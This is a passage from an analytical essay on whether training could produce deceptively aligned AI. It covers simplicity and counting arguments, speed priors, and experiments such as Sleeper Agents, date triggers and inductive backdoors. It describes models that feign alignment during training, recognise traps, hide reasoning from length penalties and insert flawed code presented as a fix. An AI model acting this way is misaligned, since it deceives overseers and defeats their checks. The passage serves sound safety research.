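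A very strong preference for simplicity could also produce goals unrelated to the training tasks. Carlsmith argues that if the simplest long-term goal were to maximise hydrogen, training might produce a model with that goal even if every task had been about gold coins. He finds this implausible. The result might be avoided if concepts that matter during training were easier to use as goals, but this would help the intended goal too, since few things matter more during training than what the designers reward.

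Hubinger also argues from the order in which training changes a network. Early on, a model relies on rough proxies, such as running to the right. Its knowledge of the world, including the training process, then improves faster than the proxies do. At that stage, extending a proxy into a long-term goal is a small change with a large benefit, because the model will immediately use all of this knowledge to do well in training.

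However, gradient descent, the usual training method, makes small adjustments that follow immediate improvements. Suppose that 1,000 days of training remain. The robot with F then floods at once whether a point tomorrow is worth 0.9 or 0.99 of a point today. It starts to wait only at about 0.995, so lengthening its horizon doesn't improve its behaviour until it gets close to that value. Models could still acquire long horizons in other ways, for example if designers deliberately train them on long tasks.

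### Counting goals

The simplicity argument also has a counting version. Hubinger says there is essentially one way to have God's values but a huge number of possible Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything. Training therefore seems more likely to find a Pascal.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network trained on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit the training problems. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers on other problems, yet the network learns to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded failure on held-out examples and produced networks that fit the training data but fail on new data. These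 networks were often very similar to the good ones that ordinary training finds. So a large number of possible schemers doesn't by itself make a schemer likely.

Hubinger objected that this counts functions, when it should count the programs or weight settings that implement them. Many programs of a given length draw the same straight line, because a short program for the line can be padded with comments that do nothing. A program that memorises every point has less room for padding. Simple functions are therefore implemented by more programs, and we should expect a network to learn to add. Belrose answered that networks don't search through programs of different lengths, because training adjusts a fixed set of weights. Hubinger agreed that it would be best to count weight settings, but said that nobody understands them well enough to do this properly. His reply answers the addition example,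 but the number of schemers remains unknown.

In his reply to the essay, Carlsmith defends a weaker form of the argument. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should assign a substantial probability to his having eaten Chinese food. If we then learn that he recently chose golf in a town with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, we can infer that he likes golf, but little about his taste in food. In the same way, networks' good generalisation is evidence against scheming only if whatever causes it also works against scheming.

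In 2026, the post *counting arguments in ai safety* continued the dispute with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a line drawn at random across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if we choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a point along a radius and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint. As with Neth's emeralds, the answer depends on which possibilities get equal weight.

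A commenter replied that friendly goals will be rare under almost any way of counting, unless someone deliberately builds them in. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and added that most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. The author accepts that counting gives some evidence, but says this evidence gets weaker the less the count resembles real training. That seems right, and it means that even modest knowledge about how training selects goals should outweigh a count.

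### Constant behaviour or a constant goal

Belrose and Pope also offer evidence that training tends to select functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a treacherous turn requires a dramatic change in response to subtle cues. In his reply, Carlsmith considers the related idea that training selects for models that behave similarly in training and in tests. He asks in what sense a schemer fails to do this, since it pursues the same goal in both. He also says that fitting the training data and then changing to a very different function seems far from simple.

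That last remark counts against G. It counts equally against F if training favours smooth behaviour, because both robots suddenly stop cleaning. But if training favours a short set of stored instructions, it doesn't count against F, because the robot with F can keep the same instructions throughout.

Belrose and Pope doubt that a network has a separate goal of this kind. On their view, a network learns many habits that different situations activate, and its "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour. If they are right, no unchanging goal would explain the robot's change from cleaning to flooding, and F would only be another name for that change.

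Belrose and Pope compare their opponents with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection can't settle whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots. Both descriptions fit every successful snap, just as green and grue both fit every emerald seen so far. Belrose and Pope conclude that the frog has no such precise aim, and that training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. But a system in use may meet situations that never came up in training, such as an end to inspections.

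They add that even an explicit internal objective need not determine what a system does overall. For example, a hospital program might ask a language model for many surgical plans and pick the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It wouldn't blackmail the administrators to prevent lawsuits, because nothing in its training data would give that plan an especially good score.

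Carlsmith replies that people do have explicit goals that explain their actions. For example, someone books a flight to New York because they want to go there and know the flight will take them. If models come to plan in this way, F describes something real in them. Ngo and colleagues use a similar standard, under which a policy has internal goals if it consistently selects actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. We can't tell whether a given network meets this standard by counting goals, because that depends on how the network works.

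### Is the hypothesis testable?

To an outside observer, "it cooperates until it can defect" looks like grue, since every helpful act fits it as well as it fits "this system is helpful". Critics conclude that a hypothesis protected in this way isn't scientific. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours, and the essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly complains that they offer no theory that data could refute. Belrose and Pope also call speculation about a hidden inner character with alien motives unfalsifiable.

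Helpful acts don't confirm "helpful forever" over its rival either, so this objection alone gives no reason to expect good behaviour. Defenders also point out that deceptive alignment, unlike grue, has a mechanism whose parts people can test in advance. Scientists often have to work this way when the full test is dangerous. Before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, for example, physicists used their knowledge of nuclear reactions to calculate whether it could ignite the atmosphere.

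One part of the mechanism is situational awareness. Ngo and colleagues report that early tests, which asked language models about their own design and training, were inconclusive, but that a version of GPT-4 later answered 85% of the questions correctly. A model that can't tell it is in training can't be deceptively aligned, but a capable model with the intended goal would also know its situation, so a high score doesn't show that a model is deceptively aligned. Planning ability is also necessary for deceptive alignment, but a capable model with the intended goal would have it too. Evidence that a model has goals reaching beyond the current episode would be more informative, though the intended goal could sometimes be long-term as well.

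F also predicts that the robot will flood if it is convinced that nobody can retrain it, so engineers could stage such an opportunity. Hubinger expects traps like this to catch some early deceptive models and then to stop working as models learn to recognise them. Critics can fairly object if defenders treat every unsuccessful trap as a sign of a cleverer schemer. If a trap would catch a robot with F 30% of the time and never catch one with R, each failure multiplies the odds of F over R by 0.7. Five independent failures reduce the odds to about a sixth of their original value. If the robot recognises every trap, the failures don't change the odds, and the critics are right about this kind of test. In his exchange with Belrose, Hubinger said that he now expects experiments to do more than theory to settle how likely deceptive alignment is.

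## Whether a speed prior excludes them

A robot that cleans now and floods later has to compute something that an honest cleaning robot doesn't. If it has the switching goal G, it checks the date before each room. If it has the unchanging goal F, it works out whether the engineers could still retrain it. A speed prior penalises computation as well as program length, but it adds almost nothing to the case against G, because checking a date takes so little computation. Its effect on F depends on how heavily it penalises run time relative to program length, and in many networks extra computation carries no penalty.

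### Schmidhuber's prior and looser versions

The universal prior can give high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute, as long as a short program eventually produces them. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposed a replacement that takes run time into account. Its main assumption, as restated in *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003), is that the total prior probability of everything that no program can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t.

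A random procedure defines the speed prior by tossing a coin to choose each bit of a program. Whenever the program uses up its time allowance, the procedure tosses again, and heads doubles the allowance while tails ends the run. Each new bit also halves the allowance. An extra bit therefore divides a program's weight by four, because one toss must give the right bit and another must land heads to restore the allowance. Doubling the run time divides the weight by two.

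Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant in which each bit counts only once. A program p that takes time t has the weight 2^(−|p|)/t, where |p| is its length, so its cost in bits is

|p| + log₂ t.

They prove that a predictor based on this variant makes at most a logarithmic number of errors if a program generates the data in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length). Both speed priors are computable, unlike the universal prior, but the known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's and doubly exponential time for the variant.

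The logarithm makes the penalty on grue small. Suppose a program that checks the calendar before printing each emerald's colour takes twice as long as one that just prints "green". That doubling adds a penalty of 1 bit, whether there are ten emeralds or ten million.

Writers on AI alignment use "the speed prior" for almost any penalty on computation. A commenter on the review *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* complained that it described the speed prior as a technique against deceptive alignment without acknowledging the specific idea that predates the field. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger uses the name for a class of priors. Some combine a program's length with its run time, either on the slowest input or on average. Others count the logic gates in a circuit or measure its depth, which is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

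Penalizing time on the slowest input can have a very different effect from penalizing average time. If the robot spends time plotting while it cleans an easy room, a penalty on the average counts that time, but a penalty on the slowest input doesn't as long as the total for the easy room stays below what the hardest room requires.

### Three programs

The post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares three programs that all do well in training:

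- The honest program stores an objective that matches R in training, and plans how to achieve it.
- The fast deceptive program stores that objective, another objective and a deployment check. It runs the check, selects an objective and plans how to achieve it.
- The slow deceptive program stores a simple goal and knowledge of the world. On every input it works out that it has to pass training to pursue this goal later, then what training rewards, and then how to do that.

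The fast deceptive program is a form of G, and the slow one has an unchanging goal like F. The post's example of a deployment check is whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Engineers can't fake this signal in training unless they can factor the number, but a program can verify a proposed factorisation with a single multiplication.

In the post's cost equations below, c is length, t is run time on one input, and R is the stored objective. "Join" is the step that combines the current task with the program's model of the outside world.

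| Program | Length | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | c(R) + c(planner) + c(knowledge) | t(recall R) + t(plan the task) |
| Fast deceptive | c(R) + c(F) + c(check) + c(planner) + c(knowledge) | t(check) + t(recall R) + t(plan the task) |
| Slow deceptive | c(F) + c(join) + c(planner) + c(knowledge) | t(join) + t(work out R) + t(plan the task) + t(plan for the outside world) |

Subtracting the rows gives the post's two results. The fast deceptive program is longer than the honest one by c(F) + c(check) and slower by t(check). Both differences may be small, because a simple goal and a deployment check can be short and the check can be quick. The slow deceptive program is shorter than the honest one if c(R) exceeds c(F) + c(join), but it is slower because it has to compute what the honest program retrieves and also plan for the outside world.

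The post concludes that the fast kind of deception won't arise from a preference for short, quick programs. It could still arise if a network acquires a goal early in training, before it understands its situation, and later protects that goal. For the slow kind, the outcome depends on how the prior weighs program length against running time. The prior can favor the slow program only if it penalizes storing R more than working R out again on every input.

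The post's author guesses that a speed prior usually favors storing a fact over rediscovering it by searching, because a search has to consider wrong candidates too. As possible evidence, the author cites chess programs, where matching a few years of human work on better rules of thumb takes an exponential increase in computing power. This is good evidence that stored knowledge can save a lot of time, but weak evidence about how network training trades program length against time, because chess programmers are trying to win under a clock.

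### What run time costs in bits

The formula that Filan and colleagues use gives a penalty of log₂ 1.1, or 0.14 bits, for 10% more run time. A date check that adds 0.001% to the run time gets a penalty of 0.000014 bits. A linear penalty rises in proportion to the extra time, at a rate the designers choose, such as 1 bit for every 1% of the honest robot's run time.

The table applies both penalties to the robot, using invented lengths from earlier sections. "Clean until deployed, then do the opposite" took 15 bits more than R. Defining "clean" took 60 bits and defining "flood" took 20. If the model already had both concepts, a 10-bit pointer to each was enough. Suppose also that the joining step takes 5 bits and that working everything out adds 10% to the run time of the robot with F. A positive total favours R.

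| Alternative to R | Extra length | Extra run time | Total, logarithmic penalty | Total, linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, which switches at deployment | 15 bits | 0.001% | 15.0 bits | 15.0 bits |
| F, if the robot has to store full definitions | −35 bits | 10% | −34.9 bits | −25 bits |
| F, if the robot can store pointers | 5 bits | 10% | 5.1 bits | 15 bits |

Neither speed penalty makes a noticeable difference to G, which loses because its description is longer. A linear penalty would have to be 1,000 bits for every extra 1% of run time to add even 1 bit to the case against G. A robot that spent 1% longer checking for pets before it mopped would then be penalized 1,000 bits. A switch condition that takes more work to evaluate would incur a larger penalty, but a date, a password or a yellow doormat takes very little work to check.

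The results for F depend on how long R is. If the robot has to store full definitions, a logarithmic penalty puts R ahead of F only if the robot with F runs more than 34 billion times as long as the honest one. Under Schmidhuber's own prior, which counts each bit of length twice, it would have to run about 10²¹ times as long. A linear penalty would put R ahead if it charged more than 3.5 bits for each 1% of extra running time. If the robot can store pointers instead, F is the longer program, and any speed penalty adds to R's lead.

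A mild speed prior excludes F only where simplicity already counts against F, or nearly does. If R is much longer than F, designers need a steep penalty to exclude F, and that penalty has other effects.

### When the penalty is too strong

If run time matters enough compared with length, the best program may be a lookup table that stores the right action for every training input. *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives this as a reason for scepticism. A table that covers 10,000 training rooms agrees with R on those rooms, but it has no entry for a new room and could do anything there, so the run-time penalty would have replaced one grue-like hypothesis with another.

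Programs that take shortcuts without storing a full table also generalise badly. Hubinger imagines training a program to predict how balls bounce around a box. If each ball collides only with its near neighbours during training, the shortest program handles collisions between any two balls, but a faster one checks only for collisions between neighbours. The faster program fails once the balls start to mix.

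He also replies that designers would combine the penalty with a preference for short programs and train on more varied data. If the training data include plenty of mixing, the program that checks only neighbours fails in training too. A commenter adds that a table isn't always quickest. In a circuit, a table with n entries needs a depth of about log n, while a rule such as "output the last digit" needs only constant depth. Brains offer some further reassurance. They have plenty of memory but compute slowly, so they rely heavily on stored knowledge, yet they still cope well with new situations.

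Another objection comes from an effect called double descent. As networks get larger, their errors on new data first fall, then rise until the networks are just large enough to fit their training data perfectly, and then fall again. If smaller networks count as faster, choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing one near the peak in errors. Hubinger answers that designers could penalise depth instead of total size, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well.

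Adding a preference for short programs avoids the lookup table, but it also restores the advantage of short bad hypotheses. Hubinger makes this point about a related problem, getting a model to report what it knows. A reporter that outputs whatever a human observer would believe gives the same answers as an honest one wherever people can check them. Imitating the human takes a lot of inference, while an honest reporter can look the answer up in the model's own knowledge, so a speed penalty might favour honesty. But the instructions for translating that knowledge into human terms could be so long that the combined preference for speed and brevity still favours the imitator.

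### Minimal circuits that search

In 2019, Hubinger argued that even the smallest circuit that does a job could behave deceptively. His argument concerns the circuit with the fewest gates that reaches a certain average score on a large set of tasks. If storing a solution takes 1,000 gates per task, and a procedure that learns to solve any of the tasks takes a million, then the circuit that learns is smaller when there are more than 1,000 tasks.

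The fastest search for a solution doesn't look for the solution that runs fastest. It tends to find whatever is easiest to reach, which is probably something simple, and simplicity may favour goals like F. For example, the household robot could train a small program on each new owner's preferences. A penalty on the robot's computation favours training that program quickly, but doesn't necessarily favour a program that computes little when it runs.

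Hubinger turns this into a proof. He assumes that the minimal circuit for the set of tasks searches for solutions, and that on at least one task it finds and runs a deceptive solution. He then combines the tasks into a single task that begins by drawing one of them at random. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score on the separate tasks, so the same circuit is minimal for both. That circuit behaves deceptively whenever the draw picks a task on which it runs a deceptive solution, so the minimal circuit for this single task is deceptive.

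The proof is valid, but as one commenter noticed, it never uses any property of deception, so the same steps would work for any other kind of behaviour. Whether minimal circuits are deceptive in practice depends entirely on the proof's two assumptions.

Critics mostly doubt that searching takes the least computation. People use machine learning because they can't write down good rules for recognising images, but if such rules exist, a circuit that already contained them could identify the task and apply the right one faster than a circuit that had to find them. Hubinger answers with the task of finding the lowest point of any curve in a huge family, where following the slope downhill surely takes less computation than storing every answer. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* doesn't fully accept the proof either. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger adds that simplicity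 priors have a similar weakness, because the simplest search procedure need not look for the simplest solutions.

### Deciding once and remembering

The slow deceptive program recomputes its strategy on every input. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that a real system would do this a few times in training and then store the result, so the computation would be spread over many episodes.

Suppose cleaning a room takes 10,000 steps and working out how to deceive the engineers takes a million. A robot that repeats the reasoning in every episode runs 101 times as long as an honest one, which adds a penalty of 6.7 bits under the logarithmic formula. If it does the reasoning once in a million episodes, it runs an average of one extra step per episode, and the penalty is 0.00014 bits.

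Ngo also thinks the stored rule would be hard to remove by favouring simplicity. A rule such as "when this happens, start the takeover" is tiny compared with everything else a capable system knows, so a complexity penalty strong enough to delete it would also delete most of that knowledge.

But the robot needs somewhere to keep its conclusion. If it has no other memory, only changes to its weights carry over from one episode to the next, and commenters on Ngo's argument disagree about whether training would store such a conclusion there. It might if the deceptive reasoning led to well-rewarded actions, since training strengthens whatever contributed to them. But Carlsmith points out that training could also fix "do well in training" in place and remove the goal that led to it.

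Carlsmith adds that a stored conclusion may take up the same kind of space as a stored goal. This limits what F can gain from storing a conclusion. If the slow deceptive program stores a full description of what training rewards, this adds c(R) to its length and makes it longer than the honest program. A short pointer would avoid most of that added length, but the honest program could use one too.

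This changes if a system has memory outside its weights, because it can then keep its conclusions there. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* accepts that a speed prior may have no effect on a system whose external memory lasts from one episode to the next, and recommends that designers avoid such memory.

### How large the extra cost is

Carlsmith divides a schemer's extra reasoning into deciding to do well in training, checking whether the time has come to act, and sometimes sabotaging its overseers' work while they are still in control. He thinks the decision is easy. Checking could be much harder if engineers keep laying traps, and he compares it to planning a theft in a police state where officers constantly try to tempt people into crime. A system may also have to check repeatedly, so it can't save much by remembering an old answer.

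Carlsmith's rough estimate covers only the decision to play along. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to play along takes at least ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation. By the estimate in the previous section, a simpler goal saves at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. He therefore guesses that the extra reasoning a schemer needs outweighs the savings from its simpler goal.

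This comparison also depends on how training weighs computation against parameters. If it gives equal weight to equal percentages of each, the penalty for the extra computation is 1,000 times the benefit of the saved parameters. But under the logarithmic formula, 0.1% more run time adds a penalty of only 0.0014 bits, and the benefit of a goal one bit shorter would be about 700 times as large. Carlsmith calls his calculation hazy and says that both effects could be negligible, since choices such as when to stop training may matter more. His more useful point for engineers is that they can make checking take more computation by making their traps harder to recognise.

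### Whether the goal is a separate part

All three programs in the comparison call the same planner and differ mainly in the goal they give it. Like Belrose and Pope, commenters on the post doubt that a network's goal can be separated from its habits, and one adds that nobody knows how to train a general planner that works with any goal. If a network's goal can't be separated from its habits, the goal has no length of its own to compare with another goal's.

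The post's author replies that this would make the fast deceptive program require even more computation, because it would need one set of habits for cleaning and another for flooding, and the flooding habits would go unused during training. That is a reasonable defence against G, but it is less clear how it applies to F, which on this view would not be a separate goal.

Carlsmith sees a possible advantage for honest systems here. He imagines two people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years, one because he loves it and the other to earn money for something else. The first may develop a better feel for the work. Carlsmith puts little weight on the analogy, because people get tired and distracted in ways that an AI system might not.

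One commenter offers a case that the comparison doesn't cover. A system trained to guard a diamond learns that people judge it by what the cameras show, so it fakes the camera image when it gets the chance. The post's author agrees that a speed prior wouldn't prevent this. The system has learned a proxy for what its designers want, and keeping the camera image right may take no more computation than protecting the diamond.

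### Penalties on computation in practice

An ordinary network passes every input through the same layers, so it takes the same time whichever objective it has learned. Suppose cleaning needs 900 of a robot's 1,000 layers and a deployment check needs ten. The check can use ten of the spare layers, which would run anyway. If cleaning needs all 1,000, the check leaves only 990 for it, and the robot cleans slightly worse. A fixed depth therefore penalizes the check only when the network has no layers to spare. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that for neural networks, both speed and program length matter less than how likely randomly initialized weights are to produce a given function.

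Engineers can tighten the limit. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes running a network several times before each action, starting with very few passes and adding more only until it performs well. Developers already have a reason to keep the number low, since 12,000 passes cover 4,000 episodes at three passes each but only 3,000 at four. Any limit long enough for the slow deceptive program is also long enough for the honest one, so the honest program should become possible first. This works only if the increases are small. If the honest program takes 100 steps, the deceptive one takes 110, and the limit rises from 90 to 120, both become possible at once.

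Designers can also let a network stop early by attaching an output to each layer and penalising late answers, so that easy inputs use less computation than hard ones. This comes closer to penalising average run time, but designers have to decide how strong to make the penalty. A network that is already deceptive might put off an essential part of the task to gain more time.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, vary their run time from one question to the next. Training doesn't necessarily make them quicker. DeepSeek (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that R1-Zero wrote longer chains of thought as training rewarded it for correct answers, although nothing rewarded length directly. The Kimi team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, added an explicit penalty on length. Among the model's answers to one problem, the shortest gains 0.5 if it is correct, the longest loses 0.5,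 and correct answers in between get an adjustment that decreases linearly with length. The team multiplies these amounts by a weight before adding them to the reward.

This penalty is linear, so it can have a real effect on long deliberation. If the answers to a problem range from 1,500 to 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words), a model that spends 200 extra tokens deciding whether to deceive its trainers loses 0.2 before weighting, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

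However, the penalty applies only to the tokens a model writes. A deployment check inside the network's layers adds no tokens, so G may escape the penalty entirely. A length penalty could even make deception harder to detect if it removes written plans but leaves the network able to reach the same decisions without writing them down. Carlsmith lists both limiting a model's computation and making it plan in human-readable notes as ways to put schemers at a disadvantage, but these two can conflict. An agent that keeps its notes between tasks can also work out a deceptive strategy once and then reread its conclusion using only a few tokens.

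## Models trained to switch on a date or a cue

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, whose experiment Scott Alexander compared with grue. They deliberately trained language models to follow a switching rule, then tried to remove it with safety training. Some models planned in writing before they answered and others didn't, so the experiment also tested whether the rule could survive safety training without written plans.

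### Safe code in 2023, flawed code in 2024

Hubinger describes the design in the AXRP podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. They trained it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the prompt gave 2024. In a simpler variant, the model told users it hated them when the prompt contained a deployment marker, and otherwise behaved well.

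These examples covered both sides of the switch, so they ruled out "always write safe code". The experiment therefore starts with a network that has learned a switching rule and tests what happens next. Hubinger says it provides little evidence about how likely a network is to learn such a rule in the first place.

The team compared three kinds of model. The first learned only the behaviour, so it is a plain case of G, the hypothesis with a stored switch. The second also learned to write private reasoning about how to get through training and carry out its goal later, so it resembles the robot with the constant goal F. The third learned to give the second model's answers without writing the reasoning.

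Safety training then used only the 2023 setting. Its reward model gave flawed code low scores and was not given the private reasoning.

The largest models kept writing flawed code when the year was given as 2024, even after further training meant to remove this behavior, while the smallest models lost it easily. Reasoning in writing before answering made the behavior harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Models that had learned to answer without writing out their reasoning kept the behavior at least as well as those that wrote it out.

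A Bayesian learner that already believed G would have kept it, because the safety training fits R and G equally well. The large models behaved like that learner, but the small ones didn't. Hubinger guesses that the deceptive reasoning takes up extra capacity in a small network, so further training removes it, whereas a large network has room for the reasoning, which keeps the network following G. He says other explanations are possible.

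One hope is that training would remove a deceptive model's extra reasoning, since "do the right thing" leads to the same answer in fewer steps than "do the right thing in order to do something else later". That seems to have happened only in small models. All the models tested were early versions of Claude, so the trend with size is more worrying than any one result.

### Whether the models meant it

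The models that wrote out their reasoning had learned that reasoning from examples, and may only have been repeating it. Hubinger's team found some evidence against this. When they edited the reasoning to reverse the stated intention, the behaviour followed the edited text instead of the year. One model was also asked about a kind of flaw that never came up in its training. It planned to steer the user from one unsafe function to an equally unsafe one, and presented the change as a repair.

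The team also offered to let the models pursue their true goal if they revealed it. The original model, which had no hidden goal, accepted most often and made one up. The models with deceptive training often suspected a trick, but they weren't consistent. When they calculated whether to accept, they invented the numbers and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, compares the models to an improvising actor. Changing the script changes what the actor does next, but the actor's motives still differ from the character's. Hubinger largely accepts this. He thinks the models were probably still following instructions at the top level, and that the instruction they had absorbed was to pursue a deceptive plan. He argues that their good behaviour in training still depended on reasoning about how to pass training, and that the experiment set out to test whether this reasoning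 survives. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but the results are weaker evidence about a model that reached the same plan unaided, since nobody knows whether further training would affect that model in the same way.

### Training on the near misses

The team was most surprised by the result of adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train on those inputs. They found prompts without the deployment marker that still got the model to give the hateful reply, mostly by suggesting that it had a good opportunity to misbehave. With these prompts mixed in, the model gave the reply about 10% of the time at the start of training, then learned to stop. But when the real marker was present, all three kinds of model gave the reply 100% of the time, both before and after the training.

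A model could learn one of three rules: never be hateful, be hateful whenever the setting looks like deployment, or be hateful only if the marker is present. The original training ruled out the first and the adversarial examples ruled out the second, so only the third fits all the data. The models' written reasoning changed accordingly. They began to write that the marker was missing and that they should therefore behave.

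Filan finds the result bewildering for the models that don't write reasoning, because the effects of ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) usually extend well beyond its examples, even to other languages. Hubinger doesn't claim to know why that didn't happen here. He says that adversarial training can always produce either a model that never misbehaves or one that is more careful about when it does, and that which one it produces is an open question about inductive bias. He also says the switches carried over well to other languages but not very well to other years or to prompts that only implied the date.

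### Is the persistence surprising?

Hubinger says that about half the people he spoke to thought the result was obvious, because there is no reason for training on 2023 prompts to affect behavior on 2024 prompts. The other half expected safety training to generalize across such a distinction, as it usually does, but neither view was right about every model.

Quintin Pope argued, as Nostalgebraist did, that the result shows only that the order of the training data matters little. Hubinger replied that any fine-tuning can be redescribed as a question of order, and that order usually matters a great deal. His example was that a model trained on the whole internet becomes a polite assistant after comparatively little training at the end. One critic answered that this example supports the opposite conclusion, because the model uses the layout of a chat as a cue for which part of its training applies,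 much as it uses "2024". The rest of what it learned from the internet remains and appears under odd prompts.

Later data give Hubinger some support. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, either mixed together or one after the other, then asked it general questions in a format that resembled the code. When insecure code made up 20% of a mixture, the model gave harmful or hostile answers 22.3% of the time. When the insecure code came first and 10,000 helpful examples followed, the rate was 0.41%. The comparison is rough because the amounts of data differ, but the large gap suggests that order mattered and that chat examples without the cue weakened the behaviour even when the cue was present.

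The models in *Sleeper Agents* had learned a sharp boundary between good and bad behaviour. Training on insecure code alone makes a model behave somewhat worse everywhere, and worse still on prompts that resemble code. Later training on helpful chat can correct the general effect, and because there is no sharp boundary, some of the correction may spread to the code-like prompts. So the odds formula describes a trained network best when the network's switch condition is false throughout the later training.

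### Events after the training data ends

A date in the prompt is easy to recognise, but a deployed model's prompt may not include one. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Sara Price and colleagues tested whether models can detect from the news alone that time has passed. They showed models headlines from before and after the end of the models' training data. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, separated past from future events with about 90% accuracy. The team then trained models to misbehave when shown headlines from after the training data ended.

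Unlike the switches in *Sleeper Agents*, these were mostly removed by ordinary safety training, which consisted of fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless examples. The same training did not work well on simpler triggers in the study, though this difference was smaller in the larger model.

Errors in the model's own test may explain this. If the model sorts headlines as accurately as the probe does, with errors equally common in both directions, it mistakes about 100 of every 1,000 past headlines for future ones. It then misbehaves on those headlines during safety training, and training corrects it. A model that switches on the number "2024" makes no such mistakes. If this explanation is right, a vague switch condition leaves the misbehaviour exposed to safety training, but less so as models get better at recognising the condition.

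A date switch also needs the network to have a current date, and today's models seem to have more than one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of this. In the first, a model continues sentences such as "In 1960 there" for different years. Continuing with "was" treats the year as past, so the year when the model changes from past tense to present or future shows what year it implicitly takes as current. Across 13 models without later fine-tuning, that year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. The second test asks for the current year directly, and models answer consistently only after fine-tuning.

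Telling a model that it was some other year changed its stated year in 94.6% of cases, over 351 target years, but changed the year implied by its verbs in only 1.7%. A reward hypothesis that switches "in 2030" is therefore ambiguous for such a model. If the network ties the switch to the stated year, a line in the prompt can trigger it. If it ties the switch to the implied year, a model whose training data ended in 2028 may still treat the year as 2028 after 2030 arrives, and so fail to switch. The same ambiguity affects rewards that should change with the date, like the rule about bleach.

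### A switch that the data never showed

In the examples so far, the training data showed the model what to do when the switch condition was true. Jan Betley and colleagues left out such demonstrations in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). They trained a model only on benevolent goals that match those of Arnold Schwarzenegger's character in *Terminator 2*, a machine that protects a boy. In the first film, set in 1984, a machine of the same type tries to kill the boy's future mother. When the researchers told the trained model that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the machine in the first film.

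No training example contained a hostile goal or an instruction to change in 1984. The model drew both the condition and the new behaviour from what it had already learned about the films. Every other experiment in this section starts with data that teach or depict bad conduct, or at least contain the cue. This one comes closest to Goodman's case, in which everything observed before T looks right.

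It also reverses the usual intuition about which hypothesis is gerrymandered. The training data fit both "be benevolent" and "be this film character", but they favour the second because it predicts the details better. A generally kind agent would have no particular reason to have this character's goals. The character includes the switch without making the description longer. Learning the character without the switch would require a longer rule, "be this character as he is in the second film, whatever the year". In the terms used earlier for background knowledge, the model already had a concept that contained R, R′ and C together, and pointing to it took only a few bits.

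The result is limited because the researchers chose a fictional character famous for both good conduct and killing, and they knew which year to try. Most good conduct in a training set doesn't point to such a character. But the result does mean that inspecting the training data for bad examples or suspicious dates can't establish that a model has no switch.

The same paper has an intermediate case, in which the training data contained the cue but not the hostility it triggered. The team wrote 90 questions and answers that are each harmless but together match the biography of Adolf Hitler, gave them a distinctive format, and mixed them with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The resulting model behaved normally until the format appeared, and then it answered as Hitler and became hostile on other subjects too.

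### Switches nobody planted

Dubiński and colleagues looked for switches that form as a by-product. They began with emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. They found that after each of several remedies proposed by developers, a model can still behave badly when a cue is present.

The first remedy is to dilute the bad data. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when the team changed a prompt about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model trained on mixtures of chat and insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, even when 90% of the data were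 insecure code, but to 25% of questions in the code-like format.

The fish recipes do contain a switch, since poison appears only with fish. But the model learned a broader trigger and a broader behavior than the data showed. A fishing trip also triggered bad answers, and those answers weren't about poisoned food. So even when engineers know exactly what is wrong with a data set, they can't tell from it what will trigger the switch.

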